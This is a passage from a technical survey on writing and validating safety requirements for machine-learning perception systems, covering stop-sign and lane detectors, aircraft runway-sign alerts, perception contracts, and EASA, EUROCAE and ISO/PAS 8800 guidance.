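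More recent evidence comes from companies that make safety-critical products. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025 about perception systems for cars. "Requirements debt" means requirements that a team leaves incomplete, inconsistent or out of date and must fix later at greater cost.

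The interviewees described models, sensors and rules that change faster than the documents. Saeeda and Abraham report that this leads to "semantic drift", where the written requirements no longer match what the retrained system does. They also report that a validation backlog builds up because software updates arrive faster than teams can check them, that safety evidence falls behind, and that performance thresholds become inconsistent between releases.

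One machine-learning engineer said the main requirement was that a more important improvement elsewhere had to justify any drop in performance. This may be sensible for the product as a whole, but it can hide a growing hazard. A new version might detect more cyclists by day but fewer pedestrians at night, and still count as an improvement overall. If each hazard has its own limit, the team can accept that trade only if the new version stays within both limits.

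Neutral requirements don't go out of date each time someone retrains a model, but they do when the law or the car changes. An engineering manager told the researchers that the industry once had to consider only the tests of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, but that tests now vary from country to country. The study also doesn't compare teams that follow the independence rule with teams that don't. It shows how requirements go out of date, but not how often this happens or whether it has caused accidents.

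### Changing a requirement without lowering the target

AMLAS calls for teams to revise earlier work, including the requirements, so the rule can't mean that the first number is final. Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish three responses to a failure, one for each letter of the formula. Engineers can change the machine (S), specify more precisely the conditions in which it has to work (D), or revise the requirement itself (R). A weaker R is always easier to satisfy, and the formula can't show whether engineers revised it honestly.

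The earlier stop-sign illustration shows the difference. It allowed the car one missed sign per million kilometres and the detector one in 3,330, given a stop sign every three kilometres and a map that independently showed 99 of every 100. Suppose that after months of training the detector still misses one in 1,000. The team could respond in these ways:

| Response | Signs the detector may miss | Signs the car will miss |
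|---|---|---|
| Improve the detector | 1 in 3,330 | 1 per million km |
| Extend the map to 997 of every 1,000 signs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per million km |
| Keep the car on roads with a stop sign only every 10 km | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per million km |
| Accept the detector and change nothing else | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 300,000 km |

With a better map or quieter roads, the detector's requirement falls to exactly what the detector can achieve. This is legitimate, even though it resembles the mistake the rule should prevent, because the car as a whole is no more dangerous than before. If the team accepts the detector without either change, the car will run more than three times as many stop signs. The detector's number is the same in all three cases, so a reviewer who sees only that number can't tell which case applies.

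A change to the stated operating conditions has to change when or where the car actually drives. Bennaceur and colleagues treat a failure in extreme fog as a sign that the engineers have not defined those conditions well enough. The team may exclude such fog if the car can recognise it and stop safely. If the cars keep driving in it, the exclusion only removes the failures from the test results. The team cannot exclude small children, even if the detector performs badly on them, because the car will still encounter them on the street.

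Sometimes the requirement itself is wrong. New accident data may show that needless stops are more dangerous than the engineers thought, or brake tests may show that the car can stop in a shorter distance. In such cases, even relaxing the requirement can be justified. A useful test is whether the team would make the same change if the model had already passed. A team that had overestimated the braking distance could reduce the 80-metre requirement even if its detector worked perfectly at 100 metres, but it would have no such reason to let the car run three times as many stop signs.

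## How does a requirement on the component become a target for the model?

A requirement might limit how many stop signs a car may run. Developers test networks on labelled images, so someone has to convert that limit into a score on those images before they can decide whether a network is good enough. AMLAS does this in its second stage. A mistake in the conversion is hard to notice later, because the network can pass every test against the wrong score.

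### Performance and robustness

Paterson and colleagues expect at least two kinds of requirement on a model. A performance requirement sets a minimum score on expected inputs. A robustness requirement lists the conditions under which the model must maintain that score.

For the stop-sign detector, the performance requirement is a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. The robustness requirement applies the same score across four levels of rain, four of fog, four angles of glare (including none), three levels of light, three degrees of obstruction and three degrees of damage. These conditions make 1,728 combinations. Domain experts choose the features and their ranges.

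Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, disagree with keeping performance and robustness requirements separate, although several of them also wrote AMLAS. They attach a set of conditions to every performance requirement and treat robustness as the range those conditions cover. Pai also wants to combine the two, but he regards a failure on unusual inputs as a sign that the engineers described the operational design domain (ODD) badly, and proposes reserving part of the model's permitted error for such failures. He has not yet worked out how large that part should be.

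Attaching the conditions to each requirement seems safer. "A score of 0.90 over all levels of fog" could mean 0.90 at each level or 0.90 on average, and a detector that misses almost everything in thick fog might still meet the average.

### Checking the conversion

Paterson and colleagues describe two common ways to validate model requirements. Domain experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them and observe how it behaves.

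The simulation can use a program that makes errors at exactly the permitted rate in place of a trained network. If the simulated car crashes, the requirement is too weak, and the team learns this before collecting any training data.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations of this kind, in which a car follows another vehicle. The longest period without a detection affected the collision rate much more than the overall detection rate did. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap between detections was short. A requirement that states only a percentage of frames therefore leaves out the length of the gaps, which is more important.

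Simulation can also reveal missing requirements. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests six types of perception error in simulation. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, angular drift and delay all significantly increased the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought the car closer to other objects but did not significantly increase those odds in the scenario tested. The result for delay supports adding a time limit to the three stop-sign requirements.

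A simulation covers only the error patterns that engineers put into it. Reviewers can suggest others and catch mistakes that no simulation would show, such as a limit in the wrong unit.

### From missed signs to missed images

Pai works through the conversion from component requirement to model target for the aircraft system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs. The component confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. The fault tree by Dmitriev and colleagues allows 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. Since an aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

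Seven misses are enough to prevent confirmation. If the detector misses each image with probability m, and the misses are independent, the probability of no confirmation is

P = Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For m = 0.1, there are 792 ways to miss exactly seven images, each with a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵. That comes to 4.7 in 100,000. Eight or more misses add another 0.3, so the total is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit.

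The total reaches 2 in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires a true miss rate of at most 0.124 and a measured miss rate of at most 0.1 on the test data, which means a recall of at least 0.9. The measured limit is stricter because the miss rate on a test sample can differ from the rate across all the images the aircraft will encounter.

He then calculates how many test images this takes, using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one:

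n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerated difference between the measured and true rates, and δ is the accepted probability of a larger difference. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent images. He points out that the bound is pessimistic and that other methods could give a smaller number. The usual normal approximation would give about 6,800.

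The target also depends on how many detections are needed for confirmation. By the same binomial formula, requiring five detections would allow a miss rate of about 17%, and requiring seven would allow only about 8%. Dmitriev and colleagues used a different distribution and chose five detections with a miss rate of up to 19%. With those values, the binomial formula gives about 4 missed confirmations in 10,000, twice Pai's limit.

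A lower threshold also makes it easier for false detections to trigger an alert. Pai has not yet analysed false detections, and acknowledges that this omission makes his requirements too optimistic.

One of his ten requirements also fits poorly with the rest. It limits the share of misses in a set of 12 images to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. If the limit applies to every set, the detector may miss at most two images per set, even though the confirmation step allows six misses. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed the limit in about one set in nine.

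### When misses come together

The binomial formula is valid only if missing one image doesn't make the detector more likely to miss the next. Pai admits this condition is not met, because the images come from a continuous video of the same scene.

In the extreme case, the detector either finds a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. A miss rate of 0.1 per image then means the component fails to confirm one sign in ten, 500 times the limit.

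A much milder pattern also exceeds the limit. Suppose one sign in 20 is dirty, and the detector misses half the images of dirty signs but only 7.9% of the images of clean ones. The average miss rate is still 10%. Even if the misses are independent for each sign, the component will fail to confirm 39% of the dirty signs, which is 1.9% of all signs and nearly 100 times the limit.

Such patterns are realistic. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, so successes and failures persist. For example, black cars absorb the light from a laser scanner. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a case in recorded driving data where a detector missed the vehicle ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. To avoid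 a collision by braking alone, the car would have needed the hardest deceleration on the paper's scale, although a gentle lane change would also have worked.

Pai replies that he uses the binomial model to define the requirements, not to verify them. The component must still pass tests on realistic, correlated images. He also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so requirements based on them meet the safety limit "by construction".

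The first part of this reply is sound as long as engineers test the whole component against the limit of 2 in 10,000. A test on complete approaches to signs would reveal the problem with dirty signs, whatever the detector's average score. The second part is much weaker, because the limit follows from the per-image target only if the misses are independent. If they aren't, a detector can meet that target while the component fails far too often.

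The per-image target isn't strictly necessary either. A detector that missed every second image would have a miss rate of 0.5, but the component would still confirm every sign. The target of 0.1 helps developers compare networks, but showing that a network meets it does little to establish whether the aircraft is safe.

Testing the component directly takes much more data. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, use a simple lower bound on the number of independent trials:

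n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

Here α is the limit on the failure rate and δ is the accepted probability of wrongly concluding that the system meets it. For Pai's limit and a δ of 5%, the aircraft would need to complete about 15,000 approaches to signs without a failure. At 12 images per approach, Pai's 26,393 images would cover about 2,200 approaches. Repeated visits to the same few airports would provide less evidence than visits to new ones, because a trained network tends to make the same mistake on the same sign.

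The requirement can instead specify the dangerous sequence itself. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Its tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. A requirement for this car could limit how often the detector misses the vehicle 14 times in a row. *The missing link* (2021) sets out a safety case that connects error rates in single frames to hazardous sequences. The connection can differ between conditions, since rain, for instance, may make errors last longer.

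### Keeping a car in its lane

Shahbeigi and colleagues attempt a longer chain of requirements for a car that steers itself along the centre of a highway lane. A network detects the lane markings in camera images. A tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre, and a controller steers. The chain runs as follows:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per hour |
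| Perception | Misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for no more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 in a billion per hour |
| Perception | Rely on earlier markings for no more than 0.94 seconds when current ones are unavailable |
| ML component | Limit position errors, missed markings and false markings, and how long they last |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and a mean squared position error below "0.66 m" |

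The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.7 metres, so a centred car has 95 centimetres on each side. An error of 0.66 metres leaves 29 centimetres. Since the paper equates 0.94 seconds with 94 frames, the camera must deliver 100 frames a second. The 143 frames therefore last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

For the requirements on the component, Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a template with eight parts. An illustrative requirement for this car could fill them as follows:

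- **Context:** on a straight highway in daylight
- **Condition:** when lane markings are visible
- **Metric:** the error in the car's sideways position
- **Relation:** shall not exceed
- **Acceptance criterion:** 0.66 metres
- **Input number:** for more than 143 consecutive frames
- **Probability of failure:** except with a stated probability per hour
- **Confidence:** with a stated degree of certainty in that figure

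Shahbeigi and colleagues compare this with a conventional requirement, which is only that the detector shall output lane positions when markings are visible. It sets no limit on errors or on how long they last. The "input number" is especially useful because filling it in requires the writer to decide whether a limit applies to single frames or to sequences. The paper leaves the details of the confidence entry to later work.

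### Where the lane-keeping chain breaks

The first weak step is setting the accuracy target. Shahbeigi and colleagues want the probability of 143 wrong frames in a row to stay below 6 in 10 billion. Assuming that each further error in a run is 1.05 times as likely as the one before, they calculate that at most 2.7% of frames may be wrong, so accuracy must be at least 0.973. They then choose a lower target, 0.889, citing a balance with "architectural mitigations and offline validation results".

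The chosen figure allows 11.1% of frames to be wrong, about four times the calculated share. Other parts of the car might justify this, just as a better map could justify a weaker stop-sign detector, but Shahbeigi and colleagues don't calculate how much those parts contribute. Using validation results is more worrying because it lets the model's performance influence the target, which the rule about technology-neutral requirements should prevent.

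The stricter figure is also doubtful. Shahbeigi and colleagues defer their full derivation, but multiplying 143 probabilities, each 1.05 times the one before, gives their 2.7%. From the 76th frame on, these values exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability, and the final one is about 27. If they are capped at 1, the same method allows about 24% of frames to be wrong, and an accuracy of 0.889 easily meets that requirement.

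That still wouldn't show that 0.889 is safe. In the capped version, one wrong frame raises the chance of an error in the next only from about 24% to 25%, although the two frames are a hundredth of a second apart and almost identical. If that chance were 99%, about a quarter of all errors would last 143 frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues accept that some failures can persist with certainty, and say that developers must eliminate these because a probability target can't control them.

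The recall and precision targets have a related problem. Shahbeigi and colleagues derive them from the 2.7% limit, not from the accuracy they finally chose. But a model that meets the recall target of 0.910 can still miss up to 9% of real markings. If it misses that many, total errors can stay within the limit only if real markings make up no more than 30% of the cases the model has to classify, and on a highway, markings are almost always present.

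The derivation's second limit lets the model report no marking in up to 79.8% of frames. That figure matches a calculation for 94 independent frames, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 in 10 billion. The second limit therefore assumes that frames don't affect each other, while the first assumes that errors become more likely as a run continues.

The last weak step is the position error. A mean squared error averages squared distances, so its unit is square metres, not metres. If the limit means 0.66 square metres, a detector that places both markings 0.8 metres too far to the left in every frame has a mean squared error of 0.64 and passes. The car would then constantly misjudge its position by more than 0.66 metres, which the perception requirement forbids after 143 frames. Taking the square root would correct the unit, but the average could still meet the limit despite a long run of large errors.

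The case is still valuable because Shahbeigi and colleagues link each target to the requirement above it, so a reader can find these gaps. If they had stated only that the model needs a recall of 0.910, reviewers would have nothing to check.

### Why an average precision of 0.90 is not enough

Paterson and colleagues replace the three requirements on the stop-sign detector (a report in 95% of frames, false reports in fewer than 1%, and positions within 1.2 metres) with a single score, a mean average precision of 0.90.

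A detector gives each box a confidence score, and developers choose the lowest score they will accept. A lower cut-off finds more real signs but also produces more false detections. Average precision summarises this trade-off across all cut-offs as the area under a graph of precision against recall. Mean average precision averages this figure over several types of object, so for stop signs alone the two are the same. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common minimum is 0.5.

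A detector can reach 0.90 and still break each of the original requirements:

- **Missed signs.** Suppose the detector finds 90% of signs with no false reports, but can't find the other 10% at any cut-off. Its average precision is 0.90, but it misses twice as many frames as the first requirement allows.
- **False signs.** Suppose the detector finds every sign but also reports a false one in 5% of empty frames. In a test set of 1,000 frames with signs and 100 without, it makes about five false reports, and its precision is 99.5%. The second requirement allows only a fifth as many. If the test set had the mix of an ordinary drive, with perhaps 36,500 empty frames for every 1,000 with signs, the same detector's precision would be about 35%.
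- **Misplaced signs.** At 80 metres, a stop sign might be 16 pixels wide. A box 12 pixels wide and high, inside the true box, has an overlap of 0.56 and counts as correct. Software that judges distance by width would place the sign about 27 metres too far away.

Paterson and colleagues recognise that developers must justify the threshold. They propose calculating distances from the images to show that an overlap that violates the precision target also violates the 1.2-metre limit. For safety, developers need to show the converse, that every error that violates the 1.2-metre limit also makes the detector fail its target, because otherwise a dangerous detector can pass.

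They also say that a single threshold is rarely enough for safety, which is good advice for their own example. The team could keep three separate targets, all measured at the cut-off the car will use: the share of frames in which the detector finds each sign, the share of empty frames in which it falsely reports one, and the position error in metres. Average precision would still be useful for choosing between candidate networks.

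Researchers have also proposed measures that give more weight to dangerous errors. *EPSM* (2025) reports average precision, recall and F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.90, but an average of 0.55 on its own safety score, which runs from 0 to 1. The scales are not directly comparable, so the results for individual scenes are more useful. The two kinds of measure agreed in most scenarios, but some scenes scored well on the ordinary measures and very badly on safety.

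*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises overlap and distance measures for treating many kinds of error alike. It proposes a measure based on simple geometric constraints and checks it against collision rates in simulation. This check is important because a new safety measure also needs evidence that it predicts harm.

### Does one target hold in every condition?

The original requirements apply throughout the ODD, so an average over all conditions can't show that a model meets them. *CUBICS* includes a test of a recent detector on a large set of American driving images. The detector found about 65% of people both overall and on clear days, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. That sample is too small for a precise figure, but the result is a good reason to collect more foggy images before relying on the average.

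Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the ODD into "partial operational domains" to make such differences visible. They start with one set of conditions, such as a sunny highway, and derive requirements for it. Then they vary one attribute at a time, for example by replacing sun with rain, and add the new domain to the first. The process ends when the domains together cover every condition that affects the model. The team also records the attributes it has left out, such as air temperature, so that reviewers can question the omissions.

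The number of domains can grow quickly. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to camera faults alone. It sorts the faults into five groups, such as ageing and dirt, and removes impossible combinations within each group, leaving 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations. If the groups never interact, there are 252 cases, but combining all five gives more than 80 million. The paper leaves the choice of the most critical cases to future work.

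The same score may also be adequate in one condition and unsafe in another. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) judges detectors by whether they recognise a stop sign before the car reaches its stopping distance. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. Rain can nearly double the distance at which the detector has to find the sign, and detection became less reliable with distance in the tests. Fog and low sun had the largest effects. Most of the tests used simulated scenes and general-purpose detectors, so the results don't show how well a production car would do.

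Patel and Jung tested whether a target met in one condition also holds in another. Their detectors find cars with a laser scanner and reject uncertain detections. The target limits the share of wrong detections among those that remain, averaged over frames. Patel and Jung chose a rejection threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and used it unchanged in another, such as rain. The test has three main outcomes: the target holds, it does not hold, or the result is inconclusive.

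With a limit of 1% and each frame counted as independent, the target was consistently missed only when a threshold was transferred between two datasets, each with its own detector. With a looser limit of 10%, it was also missed in most trials after a change from near to far distance or from clear weather to rain.

In rain, the average share of wrong detections per frame rose from about 9% to 17%, but a common overall measure did not reflect this. The area under the curve (AUC) for separating right from wrong detections rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856.

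Meeting the target could also be misleading. Where a transferred threshold still met the 1% limit, it kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A detector that rejects nearly everything makes few false reports, but it also misses most of the vehicles around the car. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target on missed objects.

These results depend on treating frames as independent, which they are not. When Patel and Jung counted each recorded drive or scene as one unit, neither dataset was large enough to show that any threshold met the 1% limit. For each condition, their formula requires at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and 368 to test it. One dataset had 150 recordings and the other had 45. For the 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign example, testing alone would take about 636,000 recordings. Teams will have to merge conditions that affect the model in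 the same way, and justify each merger.

### Perception contracts

A "perception contract" sets bounds on how far the model's output may differ from the truth in each situation, rather than using an average score. Engineers then prove that the system stays safe as long as every error is within those bounds.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a formal definition. Let x be the true state of the car, such as its distance from the vehicle ahead, and e the environment, such as fog. The perception model's output is h(x, e). The contract M(x) is the set of outputs it may give in state x. R is a set of safe states that the car must never leave. The contract has to satisfy two conditions:

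1. **Conformance:** for every state in R and every permitted environment, h(x, e) lies within M(x).
2. **Correctness:** if the controller acts on any output in M(x), the car's next state is also in R.

Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another, and the contract allows estimates from 27 to 32 metres. Engineers show correctness by proving that the controller keeps the car safe whichever of these estimates it receives, and for conformance they must establish that the network's estimate is always in that range. The contract can set wide bounds where errors do little harm and tight ones where they are dangerous. The proof of correctness doesn't assume that errors in successive frames are independent.

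*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses contracts to analyse an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates. Its algorithm adjusts the contract using both data and the safety requirement. The algorithm identifies the conditions in which the aircraft can land safely, and can also find conditions that may make landing unsafe, such as a low sun.

Conformance is the difficult part because nobody can check every possible image. Miao and colleagues learned a reversed form of the contract from data. It estimates which true states are possible given the network's output, and the controller then acts as if the most dangerous of them were real.

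They tried this in 54 simulated scenarios, in which a car follows another along a lane. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With two ordinary networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased the average journey time by 2.8%.

In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the set the contract predicted. Across the test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The proof requires 100%, so the guarantee did not apply to these scenarios. A better model than the small 2023 detector used here may raise this percentage, but engineers would still have to estimate it from samples.

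Contracts also seem better suited to measurements than to detection. An estimated distance can be slightly wrong and still within its bounds, but a missed pedestrian has no estimated distance. Engineers can address this by giving the contract a probability. *ScenicProver* (2025) defines a contract as an assumption and a guarantee, and calculates how often simulated runs satisfy it. A run also satisfies the contract if the assumption is false. If a contract assumes that a stop sign is in view and only 1% of runs contain one, at least 99% of runs will satisfy the contract even if the detector never finds a sign. Engineers should therefore also report the result for just the runs where the assumption holds.

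A contract also depends on both sides giving its terms the same meaning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces between components don't preserve that meaning. If the perception team measures distance from the camera and the braking team measures it from the front bumper, each can satisfy its own contract while the car stops a metre or two too far forward.

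## What do regulators and standards ask for before development?

The perception and braking teams that measured distance from different points could have found the mismatch by comparing their notes before either built anything. Regulators can catch similar mistakes if they ask for such notes early. In September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested basic questions that aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific could ask companies: what task the system will support, which decisions or actions it may influence, where its operational domain ends, and what it should not be used for.

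For the runway-sign alert that Pai analysed, the answer to the last question is automatic braking. Once the company has written that down, it can't easily connect the alert to the brakes later and call the change a minor upgrade.

EASA also wants authorities to ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal situations, and who is responsible when the system acts with little supervision. It advises them to get a description of the system before discussing detailed approval routes. The description should include validation evidence, which can't exist before development, so a company would have to start with a validation plan and add the results later.

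How much evidence a company needs depends partly on who checks the software's output. Suppose a maintenance company uses software to look for cracks in an aircraft's skin from photographs. If an inspector independently examines every photograph, the software may need no formal qualification under EASA's approach. If the inspector examines only the photographs that the software flags, nobody will catch a crack it misses, so the software needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

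These questions bind nobody, and EASA does not suggest that other regions copy its rules unchanged.

### What EASA expects from applicants

The questions summarise a much longer set of objectives in EASA's March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Applicants document the users, tasks and operating conditions, as well as how they collected end users' views and what they did with those views. They also break down the system's functions and assign each one to a subsystem, constituent or item. At this point they decide which items will contain machine learning.

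Applicants then classify the system by its authority. Level 1A systems improve the information people receive, and Level 1B systems help them choose between actions. An alert that reports a "No Entry" sign seems to fit 1A, but one that recommends braking would be 1B. An applicant who is unsure should assume the higher level. The level reflects the most that the system can do, so it stays the same in service even if the crew use only some of the functions.

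A system with machine learning should pose no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. This rule is clear when a neural network replaces a lookup table, as in the collision-avoidance system that Werner and colleagues studied. It is less clear for the runway alert, because the applicant could compare it with either a crew that has no alert or a warning system that uses an airport map.

EASA leaves the choice of metrics to the applicant. It gives an example of how to get from metrics to safety requirements, which in condensed form has these steps:

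1. Describe the inputs and outputs of the machine-learning item, and any conventional processing before and after it.
2. List the ways in which the constituent can fail.
3. Choose metrics, and set provisional thresholds that would meet the safety objectives.
4. Convert the metrics into failure probabilities, with a margin because the model may do worse on new data.
5. Work out how later processing changes those probabilities.
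6. Find the conditions in which the model makes large errors, and plan ways to deal with them.
7. Derive the safety requirements.

Pai's analysis of the runway alert includes several of these steps. His margin is the difference between the miss rate he allows in tests and the higher true miss rate the aircraft can tolerate.

In EASA's example, the team writes the safety requirements last, after studying the model's errors. This could lead to the mistake AMLAS tries to prevent, where a team sets the requirement to whatever the model achieves. The main protection is that the safety objectives come first and are stricter for more severe hazards. If the necessary margin turns out to be too large, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the system's design rather than relaxing the objective.

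The fourth step is the least secure. EASA acknowledges that the error estimates are averages, and that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research. An average can obscure the consecutive misses that matter most for a runway sign. EASA asks applicants who rely on two redundant items to check that their errors are uncorrelated, but the same check would be useful for successive images from one camera.

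Applicants also have to plan for inputs outside the declared conditions. They need ways to detect such inputs, to keep the constituent delivering the intended behaviour outside its own operational design domain (ODD), and to keep the system safe outside the wider operational domain.

Declaring a broad operational design domain (ODD) creates more work later. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the ODD into small boxes and checking the data in each. Each extra parameter multiplies the number of boxes, so an applicant has a good reason to declare only the conditions the aircraft needs.

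### From guidance to binding rules

EASA certifies safety-critical aviation systems in Europe, but its concept paper is not law, and the agency describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. EASA can still apply the paper to an individual project through a "certification review item", a document that records how the agency and the applicant will handle an issue that existing rules don't settle. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them, so applicants have to find their own methods.

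On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to operations where the human user is remote or absent. EASA invited comments until 12 August and described the document as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

Binding rules are being developed separately. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that organisations will have to define each AI system's operational domain and show that their training, validation and test data represent it. The proposal also limits how critical the first AI systems may be and rules out learning during operation.

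The specifications are general, and a second proposal will link them to existing aviation law. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue that proposal in 2026. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, on subjects from aircraft design to ground handling.

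The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has objected to part of the approach. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. EASA's Level 2B grants such authority, because the system takes some decisions itself while the user supervises. The association also wants AI certified to the same standards as any other system. EASA agrees about the level of risk, but the usual method for code won't work for a trained network.

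### A draft standard and a conflict over its limits

Industry is writing a more detailed standard for the same purpose. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE International calls it ARP6983. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December. A companion report on use cases has a target date of June 2027, so companies may have to apply the standard for six months without those examples.

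The publication date has already slipped. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, gave the committee's target as June 2026. The committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot.

Under the draft, engineers begin with a hazard assessment of the system's functions and set requirements at the system level. They may use the standard only if that assessment leads to a moderate or low level of development rigour. This is where the draft differs from EASA's concept paper. Aviation uses several scales for this rigour, and the strictest level on each is A or 1:

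| Scale | Strictest level EASA will accept at first | Strictest level in the draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Development assurance level (aircraft) | C | C |
| Software assurance level (air traffic services) | 3 | 2 |
| Assurance level (air traffic services) | 4 | 3 |

The draft standard and EASA set the same limits for equipment on aircraft. But a company building a tool for air traffic controllers at software assurance level 2 could follow the draft standard and still find that EASA would not initially accept the product. EASA set its limits in 2024 and plans to revisit them as experience grows, so the difference may disappear. Until then, a company should check both texts before choosing machine learning for such a tool.

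### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 asks for a similar early description. In his use case for BSI, the British standards body, Hawkins starts with the whole car and shows where the sign detector fits among the car's other sources of information. He then defines the input space and adopts the safety requirements that the vehicle's engineers allocated to the AI system.

The developers refine these into "AI safety requirements", each of which must be traceable to its origin. The origin can be an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or something that might cause the system to fail. For example, a requirement to find half-covered signs might come from discovering that hedges often hide them. The developers must also justify that the refined requirements are reasonable, and later that the chosen AI technology can meet them.

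The specification works alongside two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers still have to follow ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and ordinary design faults, such as a bug in the code that resizes images. Hawkins uses both standards in the vehicle analysis that produces the allocated requirements. His example covers only errors that arise because the machine-learning component isn't good enough, and he assumes that other work deals with the hardware and execution platform.

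The first description of the operating conditions doesn't have to be final. Hawkins adds detail as the team learns which features of the road affect the detector. Even an early version helps the team check its data. In his example, the car will drive in Britain, but the team has about 52,000 images from German roads. Because the requirements specify British signs, the team knows to remove images of signs that Britain doesn't use.

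Removing images does not fill gaps in the collection, however. Britain has 40 mph limits, and a detector trained without images of "40" signs would learn nothing about them. The label also has to record the unit, or another part of the car has to determine it, since 50 km/h is 31 mph.

ISO/PAS 8800 can call for a traceable safety requirement, but it can't ensure that the requirement is well worded. In Hawkins's use case, the limit on false detections is that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He presumably means that it must avoid a false detection in more than 99% of frames, but the wording could also allow the detector to report a nonexistent sign in up to 99% of frames. A supplier and a car maker should agree on the meaning before signing a contract.

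### Medicine and the stated purpose

In medicine, the purpose a company declares for its product can determine whether it is a medical device. MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, describes medical device software as software intended, alone or in combination, to fulfil a medical purpose. A program that suggests a diagnosis from a consultation has a clear medical purpose, but one that only transcribes the consultation may not, even if both use the same speech model.

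Developers in Great Britain must by law determine whether their technology is a medical device, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, which advises on health and social care. The answer isn't always obvious. In July 2026, the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on the medical device status of "ambient voice technology", which listens to consultations and drafts notes. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) alerted hospital trusts to the guidance on the same day.

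The EU AI Act also makes the provider's duties depend on the declared purpose. Its wording on high-risk systems, quoted in part in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, requires providers to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when the system "is used in accordance with its intended purpose".

Suppose a company declares that its software warns of sepsis before a doctor suspects it. A warning that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics then fails the declared purpose, and the company has to analyse that risk. If the company declares only that the software summarises a patient's record, a late warning may not appear in the risk analysis, even if nurses use the summary to look for sepsis. A reviewer should therefore compare the declared purpose with the company's advertising and with what staff do in practice.

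The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in phases. Makers of medical devices with AI must comply with both the Act and the law on devices, although MDCG strongly encourages them to combine the paperwork. For aviation, by contrast, Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA has to make the Act work with existing aviation safety rules. Aircraft makers should therefore eventually find most of the requirements in aviation rules.

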